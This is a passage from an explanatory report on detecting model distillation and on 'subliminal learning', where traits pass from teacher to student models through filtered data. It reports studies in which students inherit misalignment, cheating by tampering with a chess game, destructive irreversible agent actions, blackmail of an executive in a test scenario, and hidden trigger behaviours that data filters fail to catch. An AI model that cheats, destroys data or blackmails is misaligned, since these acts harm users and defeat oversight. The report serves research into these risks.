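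Choosing the most likely teacher from a list of candidates is also easier than deciding whether the list includes the teacher at all. To decide that, the tester has to set a minimum lead that the top candidate must have over the next. Rawat and colleagues caught 13 of 19 students with no false accusations when they set the minimum using other students of the same teachers. When they set it without any examples from the teacher in question and then removed that teacher from the list, the test incorrectly identified another candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. A tester investigating a new model would often face these harder conditions.

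The researchers then tested models whose history is disputed or unknown. When they compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, with its November 2024 preview, DeepSeek's R1 was clearly the leading candidate for its teacher. The dates are consistent with this, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between the two QwQ releases.

For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. o1 has an unusual habit of using characters outside the basic English set. The researchers' measure of this habit was 0.94 for R1 and at most 0.04 for the control models, though the baselines differ and the sizes are only roughly comparable.

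This is reasonable evidence that text from o1, or from a model that had learned from it, reached R1. It doesn't contradict what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees, since DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on AI-written web pages. The comparison model was older and much smaller, so the result also reflects nearly everything DeepSeek had changed since then. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work, so it would be good for another group to repeat it.

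The same method ranked R1 and the QwQ preview as the likeliest teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. They call the result highly uncertain, and it would be rash to conclude from it that OpenAI had distilled a Chinese competitor's model.

### Training shadow models

Chen and Du make their innocent models to order. They trained 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on the reasoning of a Qwen teacher and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. These copies are called shadow models. For each of 500 questions, the tester asks which group the suspect's behaviour fits better, then adds up the results:

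Λ = Σ log [ p(behaviour, if trained on the teacher) / p(behaviour, if trained independently) ]

On a single question, a random student outscored a random innocent model only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The sum over all 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. If each answer were just 5 per cent more likely under one explanation than the other, 500 independent answers would give odds of about 40 billion to one. Answers from one model aren't independent, so Chen and Du don't take such odds literally and instead rank the suspect's total against the totals of the innocent shadow models.

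The test detected every student at a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent, the lowest rate measurable with 50 innocent models. Chen and Du acknowledge that the test would be expensive for the largest models. It also assumes that the tester knows some of the questions in the suspect's training data, which the teacher's access logs might supply, and that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure. I would add that a real innocent suspect may have learned from a third company's model, whose reasoning could resemble the teacher's far more closely than a reference answer does.

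### Grammar and style

An outsider may have only text from the suspected model and the candidate teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation called SCOUT. It replaces words with their parts of speech and counts sequences of three to five. For example, "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, a pattern Qwen-3-8B uses often. Llama 3.3 tends to use headings such as "Step 1", and GPT-OSS-120B writes clipped notes such as "Thus answer:".

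SCOUT builds an average profile for each candidate and drops the patterns that all of them use at similar rates. It then measures the suspect's distance from each profile and corrects for how close the other candidates already are:

Z = (suspect's distance − other candidates' average distance) / typical spread

If the suspect model's distance from one teacher is 0.30, the other candidates average 0.40 and the spread is 0.05, Z is −2. A lower Z makes it more likely that the suspect learned from that teacher. Without this correction, a teacher with an average style would look close to every model.

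Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had developed from two of DeepSeek's R1-trained students. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any further R1 text. SCOUT detected R1 in all twelve, on both mathematics and conversation, and correctly did not detect it in the two base models that had never learned from R1. An older grammar test detected R1 in nine of the twelve on mathematics but only one on conversation. Rawat and colleagues' method detected it in all twelve on mathematics, but in none on one set of conversation questions and four on the other.

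In a separate experiment, SCOUT detected 18 of 19 students in mathematics and 15 of 19 in conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT did not wrongly name another model. These were the best results among the text-only methods they compared. But the twelve public models all share one teacher, whose reasoning is published, and SCOUT can only choose among the candidates it is given. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list sharply reduced its ability to identify the exact model.

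### Descent through weights

Alpaca started from the weights of Meta's LLaMA and was trained on answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Some tests check only whether one model's weights were derived from another's.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the fact that a model memorizes recent training examples slightly better than older ones. The tester measures how well the suspect model predicts each of the developer's training examples and checks whether the predictions improve towards the end of the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, only a model descended from that training run should show this improvement.

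The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the researchers can calculate the false-positive rate exactly because the shuffle was random. They tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. One result suggested that a widely used research model was trained on a different version of its dataset than the one documented.

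This test could settle a dispute over copied weights, such as whether a company quietly built its product on Kimi. It is the wrong test for a student model that started with its own weights and learned from Claude's answers. It also requires the order of the training data, which few companies publish, although a company can run the test on its own records. Kuditipudi and colleagues also warn that similarity tests can mislead, because independently trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than a model and its descendant do.

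### Later training, mixed teachers and web text

In practice, models get more training after distillation, often learn from several teachers, and train on web data that includes many AI-written pages. These conditions affect each method differently. Where the table gives no result, the entry is an inference from how the method works.

| Method | More training | Several teachers | Teacher's text on the web |
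|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | In te Lintelo and colleagues' marked models, 1,000 more steps cut detection from over 90 per cent to 60–66 | Separate keys can tell teachers apart, though each mark may be fainter | An innocent model may pick up the mark |
| Earlier version | If that version had already learned from the teacher, the test found R1 in only 3 of 12 models | Rawat and colleagues designed it for a single teacher | Pages read since the earlier version can look like distillation |
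| Shadow models | The shadow models need the same extra training | They need the same mixture | The innocent ones need to have read the same pages |
| SCOUT | Found R1 in 12 of 12 models, but later fine-tuning on other answers can hide a teacher | One model moved towards both of its known teachers | Habits that spread online can make innocent models look similar |
| Training order | Mostly survives fine-tuning | Makes little difference, since the test looks for copied weights | Makes little difference, for the same reason |

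Rewriting the teacher's text before training also weakens the evidence. When Chen and Du had a model paraphrase the teacher's reasoning, the students' scores fell, though the test still detected them at a 5 per cent threshold. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would point to the original author or to the model that rewrote the text.

Web text is a harder problem because it makes a correct result ambiguous. Suppose Anthropic watermarked Claude and found the mark in a chatbot from Cedar, the imaginary company that downloaded Claude's answers from a public website. The test would correctly show that Cedar's model had learned from Claude, but Cedar would have broken no promise. Anthropic could reduce this ambiguity by using a different key for each suspicious account. If Cedar's model carried the mark from Alder's account, Anthropic would know which customer the text had come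 through, but not how Cedar got it.

Several of these difficulties apply at once to the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable. Outsiders can download K3 and compare it with Moonshot's earlier K2.5. But Anthropic says Moonshot was already collecting Claude's answers by February, and if K2.5 had learned from them, the comparison would hide part of the effect. Claude's full reasoning is not public, and Fable may write so much like Anthropic's other models that a test could not distinguish them. The accuser, Anthropic, is also the party that could run the best test, because it has the hidden reasoning traces and the logs.

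A negative result proves even less. Jang and colleagues write that "non-detection does not establish non-use". All the student models in these studies learned from text, so the results also don't cover a developer who took only grades from another company's model.

### Models that give another company's name

A chatbot's claim to be another company's product doesn't prove that it was distilled from that product, though people often treat it as proof. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT. A year earlier, xAI's Grok had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies, and Google's Gemini had told people who asked in Chinese that it was Baidu's chatbot. If such statements were proof of distillation, Gemini's answer would mean that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

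Web text could also explain a wrong name. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said at the time that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that Grok had picked some up by accident. His explanation was plausible, and Elon Musk's later admission that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology doesn't show that it was false. Both could be true, perhaps of different versions of Grok, and we can't tell from a wrong name whether it came from web text or distillation.

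A model's answer about its own name can also depend on hidden instructions, the language of the question or chance. The name may even be correct, because if Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, a reply in which "Kimi" called itself Claude might have come from Claude.

The absence of a wrong name is also weak evidence of innocence, because a developer with something to hide could find and delete such statements with a simple search. Google DeepMind filtered them out for Gemma 4. A wrong name is a reason to run one of the proper tests, but it adds little to their results.

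### How often an accusation would be right

Suppose a company tests 1,000 models, 50 of which were trained on its own model's outputs. Suppose also that the test catches 80 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 1.3 per cent of the rest. These rates resemble te Lintelo and colleagues' results for single texts, but applying them to whole models is an assumption.

The test flags 40 of the 50 students and 1.3 per cent of the other 950 models, which is about 12. So about 40 of the 52 flagged models, or 76 per cent, are students. If only 10 of the 1,000 models are students, the test flags 8 of them and about 13 other models, and 38 per cent of the flagged models are students. The percentage is lower because the second group contains fewer students, although the test's error rates are the same.

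The false-positive rate matters most when students are rare. If the company could cut it from 1.3 to 0.1 per cent, about 89 per cent of accusations would be right even with only 10 students. The rate can also be much higher, as in Rawat and colleagues' test, which made 5 false accusations in 19 trials with an unfamiliar teacher. If 50 of the 1,000 models were students, and the test had that false-positive rate and a detection rate of 13 in 19, only about one accusation in eight would be right. Nineteen trials are too few to establish the rate, but they show why nobody should scan every model on a public website and publish a list of culprits.

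Investigators can use other evidence to narrow the list of suspects before running the test. Suppose access logs reduce the list to companies that received the teacher's answers, and half of those companies trained on them. With its 1.3 per cent false-positive rate, the original test would then be correct for about 98 per cent of the companies it flagged.

### What a court would need

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether the field accepts it. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must then show that its account is more likely true than not.

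The error rate would probably cause the most trouble. Chen and Du argue that enforcement requires a p-value and a known limit on false positives for a particular teacher and suspect. A court would want that limit to come from similar models trained on the same kind of web pages but on other teachers' outputs. An expert should fix the questions, candidate teachers and threshold before examining the suspect, because testing twenty unrelated teachers at a 5 per cent threshold will produce one false match on average.

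The defence would need to repeat the test. For a watermark, that would require giving the secret key to an independent expert under a confidentiality order, since anyone who learned the key could remove or forge the mark. For Rawat and colleagues' method, it might require handing over reasoning that the company has worked hard to keep private.

Even a sound positive result would show only that the teacher's text had reached the student. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer obtained it by breaking a contract or evading a ban. Jang and colleagues say that results like theirs are not conclusive and need independent evidence alongside them. A test may therefore be most useful early in a lawsuit, when it can help persuade a judge to order the developer to produce its training records.

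## Experiments on hidden traits in generated text

A lineage test can show that a student was trained on a teacher's text, but not which of the teacher's tendencies the student acquired. To study this, researchers give a teacher a known trait, remove visible signs of the trait from its text and train a student on the rest. When the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, the student often acquires the trait anyway, even from lists of numbers. A student built on a different company's model acquires little or nothing from numbers, though it can acquire a good deal from ordinary prose.

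### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They started with two copies of one model and used a system prompt to tell the first, the teacher, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, and filtered out any reply that didn't fit a strict numerical format. They then fine-tuned the second copy, which never received the system prompt, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

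The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. This comparison controls for the possibility that training a chatbot on thousands of lists of numbers changes its answers about animals regardless of which teacher produced them.

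A liking for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which had become broadly inclined to give harmful answers after training on insecure code. The student still became misaligned, even though this time they also removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

The effect also appeared with training data more realistic than random numbers. Preferences passed from teacher to student through computer code. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these traces became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and also asked language models to find the trait in the data, but neither method worked reliably.

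The effect depended heavily on how closely the models were related. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Transfer between different OpenAI models also mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI developed from the same saved weights. The *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), therefore limits its claim to teachers and students with the "same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

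### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved mathematically that if a teacher and student start from identical weights, one sufficiently small training step to imitate any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the input is about.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Call the shared starting weights w and the input x. The student's output is w·x, where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add". Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by d, so that its output is (w + d)·x. The two outputs then differ by d·x. If training penalises half the square of that difference, the student's weights change by

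step = η(d·x)x

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by d shows whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher:

d·step = η(d·x)²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's change, whatever x is.

Suppose a model has two weights, where the first mostly affects numbers and the second mostly affects opinions about owls. Let d = (0.5, 1) be the teacher's weights minus the student's, x = (2, 1) the input, and η = 0.1 the learning rate. Then d·x is 2, and the student's weights change by η(d·x)x = (0.4, 0.2). The dot product of this step with d is 0.4, which is positive, so the step is partly in the teacher's direction. Imitating the teacher's output on one input has moved the student's owl weight a fifth of the way to the teacher's.

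The guarantee covers the overall direction, not each trait. With x = (3, −1), the step is (0.15, −0.05). Its dot product with d is positive, but the owl weight moves slightly the wrong way. The theorem also covers only a single small step, whereas real training takes hundreds or thousands. It explains why unrelated data can carry a trait, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

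An experiment with handwritten digits shows the same thing in a real network. Cloud and colleagues devised the set-up, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It can then recognise digits without having seen any. In Hinton and colleagues' older experiment, the student never saw a 3 but did see every other digit.

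The guarantee disappears if the student starts from different weights, s. The difference between the outputs is then (w − s + d)·x, and the product becomes

d·step = η(d·x)² + η(d·x)((w − s)·x)

The second term can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first. In the example with x = (2, 1), if (w − s)·x is −3, the product is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the student moves against the teacher's change. Models from different companies can also differ in the number and arrangement of their weights, so a change in the teacher may have no counterpart in the student.

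### The steering-vector account

The theorem doesn't quite fit the owl experiment. That teacher had only received a system prompt, so its weights were the same as the student's and d was zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case.

Researchers recorded a model's activations, the values its layers compute as it reads a text, once with a system prompt about loving cats and once with a neutral one. The average difference between the two is a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes it favour cats without any system prompt, so the prompt works much like a fixed adjustment inside the model. After a student model trained on numbers written by the cat-loving teacher, its activations had shifted in much the same direction as the vector. Undoing that shift removed more than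 half of the student's cat-loving behaviour. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

On this account, a steering vector has two kinds of effect. Some are meaningful, such as more talk of cats, and a filter can remove them. Others are peculiar to one model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers, and these remain after filtering. The best way for a copy of the same model to reproduce the number preference is to learn the vector, which also makes it talk more about cats. In a different model, those numbers and cats aren't linked this way. To check this, Blank and colleagues steered an Olmo model with its own trait vectors and found that it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

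Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Blank and colleagues review, had already traced the signal to a small set of tokens at which teachers with different favourites would have written different things. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, add evidence that the signal is specific to each model's weights. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

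The steering account also predicts that a trait will pass to a student only if its vector can steer the model. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering did nothing for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. But Feng and colleagues later got preferences for rabbits and frogs to pass strongly in the same model by changing the training settings. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a trait can't pass.

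### Skills, triggers and neighbouring traits

The flaws that worry developers are often more complicated than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether several such flaws pass between copies of Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words. The student model learned only from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, yet its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In another, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such questions, and never when the name was a man's or there was no name. Conditional behaviour like this is hard to find by testing, because the student behaves normally until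 the condition is met.

The most worrying result came from a teacher that the researchers had steered to cheat at a computer chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it. Students trained on numbers that teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for control students.

Dubiński and colleagues also found limits to the steering account. They trained a teacher on an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have seen, and the student partly learned it from unrelated text. A single steering vector matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs between them, the vector explained 11 per cent of the variation in the right answers and the student explained 29 per cent. A student can therefore learn more than a single fixed adjustment can capture.

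Several of these experiments gave the student the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which a company buying answers from a closed model usually can't get. Text alone was less effective. It transferred letter counting but not the mathematical function, and the French habit needed 50 times as many examples to reach 17 per cent, then fell to 8.5 per cent by the end of training.

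A student may also pick up a trait that differs from its teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared students of a teacher that loved cats with students of one that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42 per cent of answers and the second in 39 per cent, against 8 per cent for the original model. Both groups had mostly picked up the topic of cats rather than the teacher's attitude to them. With the colour crimson, however, only students of the teacher that loved it often named it as a favourite.

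Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher model that preferred emerald could raise a student model's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 trials, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact flaw could therefore miss a related one. In a dispute over that related flaw, the teacher's developer could correctly say that its own model doesn't behave that way.

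### How much depends on the training method

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from using LoRA. If so, the effect would matter much less to companies that train all of a model's weights.

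Feng and colleagues tested the claim and found that the amount of data also matters. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA addition named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times increased the transfer much less than adding new examples did. Nief and colleagues had also compared LoRA additions of different sizes at a single learning rate, although the smallest ones need a much higher rate.

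The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong, but their finding still matters somewhat in practice. The simple preferences passed more easily with LoRA than with full training, which needed far more data. When Feng and colleagues tried full training with about 90,000 examples, the French habit still didn't pass. Two companies could train on the same file from the same teacher, and only one might pick up the teacher's flaw because of its training method. The student's developer chooses that method, which the teacher's developer has no control over.

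### A destructive habit in filtered agent records

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, so a bad habit can do direct damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete things, using 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as removing a file that contained malicious code. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word from a long list that included "remove", "purge" and "clean". Across three runs, 64, 245 and 127 plans remained.

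They trained students on those plans and gave them 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where an agent could either delete something or archive it, flag it or back it up. The students' first real action was destructive in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three runs, at 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent.

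Part of the increase came from the teacher's planning style rather than its destructive habit. The teacher's plans were short and went straight to one action, and a student that copies this style will delete more often simply because it doesn't investigate first. Dang and colleagues measured this with a control teacher trained on the same 150 tasks but with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. Its students chose destruction first in 6.9 per cent of trials. The biased teacher's habit still had a large effect after this correction. In a more realistic test, where agents could look around and their actions took effect, 33.9 per cent of attempts by the biased teacher's students ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control students and 6.4 per cent for the original model.

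However, the teacher and student in these main experiments were both Llama 3.1 8B, so the results are evidence about a company that distils one copy of a model into another, or about two companies that build on the same open weights. Dang and colleagues also trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the Llama teacher's plans. Qwen's rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent on average, but in one of the three runs it fell to 3.6 per cent. The control students, trained on harmless teachers' plans, were all Llama models. Their rate rose by 6 to 15 percentage points from that training alone, so the 9-point rise in Qwen could come entirely from the style of the plans.

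A smaller test on 20 tasks gives more support to transfer between model families. Dang and colleagues trained a Llama teacher to try one particular command first when changing file permissions. Qwen then trained on the teacher's filtered records, which concerned other tasks, and the rate at which it chose that command first rose from 0 to 45 per cent. The habit isn't dangerous in itself, and the researchers treat the result as a sign that an effect exists, not as a measure of its size.

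### From one company's model to another's

Disputes between companies usually involve different base models. Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, have different developers and weights, as do Claude and Qwen. For such pairs, the results depend mainly on the kind of text in the student's training data.

Number sequences transfer very little of a trait between different models. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same one million number sequences, written by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but a smaller version with two runs per student gave the same gap. According to their review, Schrodi and colleagues also saw some transfer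 through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models, and Shah and colleagues found that numbers influence a different model less readily than natural language does. Cloud and colleagues' finding therefore holds as a strong tendency, with small exceptions.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got much larger effects with prose. They told Google's Gemma 3 12B to feel warmly about something, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and had it answer thousands of everyday requests in as few words as possible. They then removed answers that mentioned the subject or that another model judged to show any warmth towards it. After training on the remaining answers, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan in 74 per cent of its answers to questions about favourites and Qwen3-14B in 96 per cent, while control students never named him.

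How closely a model was related to the teacher didn't predict these results. Gemma 4 12B, from the same developer as the teacher, named Reagan in only 6 per cent of answers. This suggests that the preference was passed on through the prose by a different mechanism than through the numbers.

The trait most likely passes to the student through the ordinary meaning of the text, in hints too weak for the filter to catch. In the set written by a teacher model that favored the United Kingdom, one answer listed "bin liners", the British term for trash bags, among the things people forget for a party. A stricter filter caught that answer, but a teacher can leave thousands of weaker hints. Feng and colleagues searched the Catholicism set for words that point to the religion without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about 1 answer in 200. When they generated a new set and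 filtered it with a different model, students named Catholicism about half as often, but they ran this test only once. Draganov and colleagues similarly suggest that models from different companies learn the same associations from human writing.

Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting experiment fits this explanation. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on the Qwen teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, and it then counted letters correctly 9.5 per cent of the time, against 9.3 per cent for a control student. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the skill. Skill at counting letters has no obvious way to affect answers on other subjects, whereas a fondness for Reagan can affect an answer about history or leadership.

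The preferences in these studies were artificial, but commercial models also have unplanned flaws. Conmy (2026) studied two of them in an informal research post, *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. One is that Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing answers that showed any negative emotion. The resulting model still expressed more distress than a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers, but the distress was mild, averaging 0.68 on a scale that runs to 10.

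Conmy's other example involved NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Google's Gemma 4 31B. In a contrived test from Anthropic, an AI agent learns of an executive's affair and can use it as leverage. Gemma blackmailed the executive almost every time. Nemotron did so in 4.7 per cent of trials at first, and in 26 per cent after training on Gemma's reasoning and answers to general prompts. The same training had no such effect on a smaller Qwen base model or on a small Llama model, which could barely follow the scenario. NVIDIA's later Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from Gemma 4 31B, but not from its reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't show that the released model has this flaw.

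| Study | Teacher and student | Training text | Trait in the student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 | Numbers | No reliable transfer | Clear transfer to GPT-4.1 nano |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.1 | Numbers | Names cats in a few per cent of answers | None before training |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen3.6 to Nemotron 3 Nano | Ordinary answers | Counts letters correctly 9.5% of the time | 9.3% for control |
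| Dang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 to Qwen2.5 | Agents' plans | Destructive first action in 25.5% of trials | 16.2% before training |
| Draganov and colleagues | Gemma 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short ordinary answers | Names Reagan in 74% of answers | None for control |
| Conmy | Gemma 4 to Nemotron 3 Super | Reasoning and answers | Blackmails in 26% of trials | 4.7% before training |

Different companies' products can still share a base model, because so many developers build on open weights. Anysphere started from Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2. If it had also trained Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5's answers, the teacher and student would have been closely related, and the relevant results would have been the stronger ones for copies of one model. For Cedar, the imaginary company that downloaded Claude's answers, the relevant results depend on where its chatbot's weights came from. Unless those weights are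 closely related to Claude's, Cedar has little reason to worry about a signal hidden in numbers, and more reason to look at the views and habits that Claude's prose might convey.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering works well on content it can recognise, such as answers that mention owls, commands that erase files and reasoning that endorses harm. Feng and colleagues' test with Catholicism suggests that a better filter can also catch some indirect hints. If a trait passes to an unrelated model only through meaning, a good enough reader could in principle find the content that carries it.

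Finding enough of the examples that carry a trait is difficult. Draganov and colleagues gave a filtering model a full description of their method, including the subject the teacher had been told to like. The filter flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the examples in any of their four sets, and GPT-4.1 still picked up the preferences from the rest. Having another model paraphrase every answer had a larger effect. The researchers call the reductions marginal, but their figures vary. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the student, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent and of Catholicism from 66 to 32 per cent, while mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

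When one copy of a model learns from another, the individual examples may contain no sign of the trait that a reader could find. Dang and colleagues added a second check, using a language model to look for any hint of destruction in the plans that had passed the first. This check passed a test on known cases and removed only 1 of the 1,200 plans. The students' average rate of destructive actions was then 41.8 per cent, no lower than before.

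The filter may even have helped pass the habit to the student. It removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans, so whole kinds of task could have vanished from the training set, and the student might have learned something from the pattern of gaps. Dang and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it. With larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and the student still picked up the habit, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

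Replacing bad examples seems to work better than deleting them. In the blackmail experiment, Conmy removed the 844 prompts that involved role-play, and the student's blackmail rate stayed at 26 per cent. When another model with a low blackmail rate answered those prompts, the student's rate fell to 8.7 per cent. After deletion, the student can still learn the teacher's behaviour from the remaining examples, whereas replacement also gives it examples of different behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that filtering fine-tuning data "frequently works surprisingly poorly" against traits such as negative emotion and blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini.

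Other checks examine the training process or the finished student. Hadley and Gultepe found that the changes a data set would make to a model align with the steering vector used to generate the data, which might let a developer test a file before training on it. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait by translating the changes in the student's weights into words. Both methods need access to a model's internals, and the researchers tested them on simple traits they had planted themselves.

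Questioning the student is easier but less dependable. When Draganov and colleagues asked ordinary students directly about their preferences, a judge model flagged something odd every time, but it also flagged 30 per cent of the clean controls. It did much worse with students that showed the preference only after a particular cue.

### From small models to commercial ones

Most of the students in these studies had between 4 and 35 billion parameters, though some experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and Conmy's Nemotron had 120 billion. There is no clear trend with size. Draganov and colleagues passed more preferences to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma than to smaller ones. Dang and colleagues found that destructive actions increased by 29 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen but only 16 points in a 32-billion-parameter one.

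The mixture of training data probably matters more. In most of these experiments, every training example came from one teacher with one exaggerated trait, whereas commercial training sets are far more mixed. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of transfer depended on the share of examples from the biased teacher rather than their number. A set with 2,000 such examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. If that holds at commercial scale, 50,000 answers from Claude would affect a company's model far more if they made up nearly all of its training data than if they were mixed with 5 million examples from other sources.

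Commercial conditions could also strengthen transfer. Real training sets are much larger, which increased transfer in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and nobody removes every example related to a trait they don't know about. Dubiński and colleagues make a similar point and say they haven't established how much this matters in production. Retraining a leading model without one teacher's material would be very expensive, but a smaller trial run with the same base model and mixture of data could show its developer much of what that teacher had passed on.

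## Experiments on traits passed through scores and preferences

A developer worried about traits hidden in another company's text could stop training on it and use that company's model only to grade or rank the student model's answers. Experiments show that traits can still pass to the student. Hidden traits, such as a fondness for an animal that no answer mentions, pass weakly, and mostly when the grading model is a copy of the student's own model. Visible traits, such as a preference for long answers, pass easily between different companies' models.

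### How grades change a model

In group-based reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage A shows how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's mean. Training changes the student's weights by

change in weights = η Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

Here π(yᵢ) is the student's probability of producing its answer yᵢ, ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest, η sets the step size, and the numbers A are the only part of the update that comes from the judge.

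Those numbers can carry a trait because a change that favours one answer also slightly changes everything else the student does. Let B measure the trait, for example how strongly the student prefers owls when someone asks for its favourite animal. Let kᵢ be the amount by which a small step towards answer yᵢ raises B. After one small update,

change in B ≈ η Σ Aᵢkᵢ

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so this sum is positive when answers with a high k tend to get high scores. The trait therefore spreads whenever the judge's scores correlate with k, even if no answer mentions an owl.

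Suppose the student writes eight lists of numbers, four that follow the instructions well and four that follow them badly. By an accident of the student's weights, half of the lists in each group nudge it towards owls (k = +1) and half nudge it away (k = −1). A neutral judge gives each good list 8 and each bad list 4. An owl-loving judge gives the same scores, plus half a point for every list that nudges the student towards owls.

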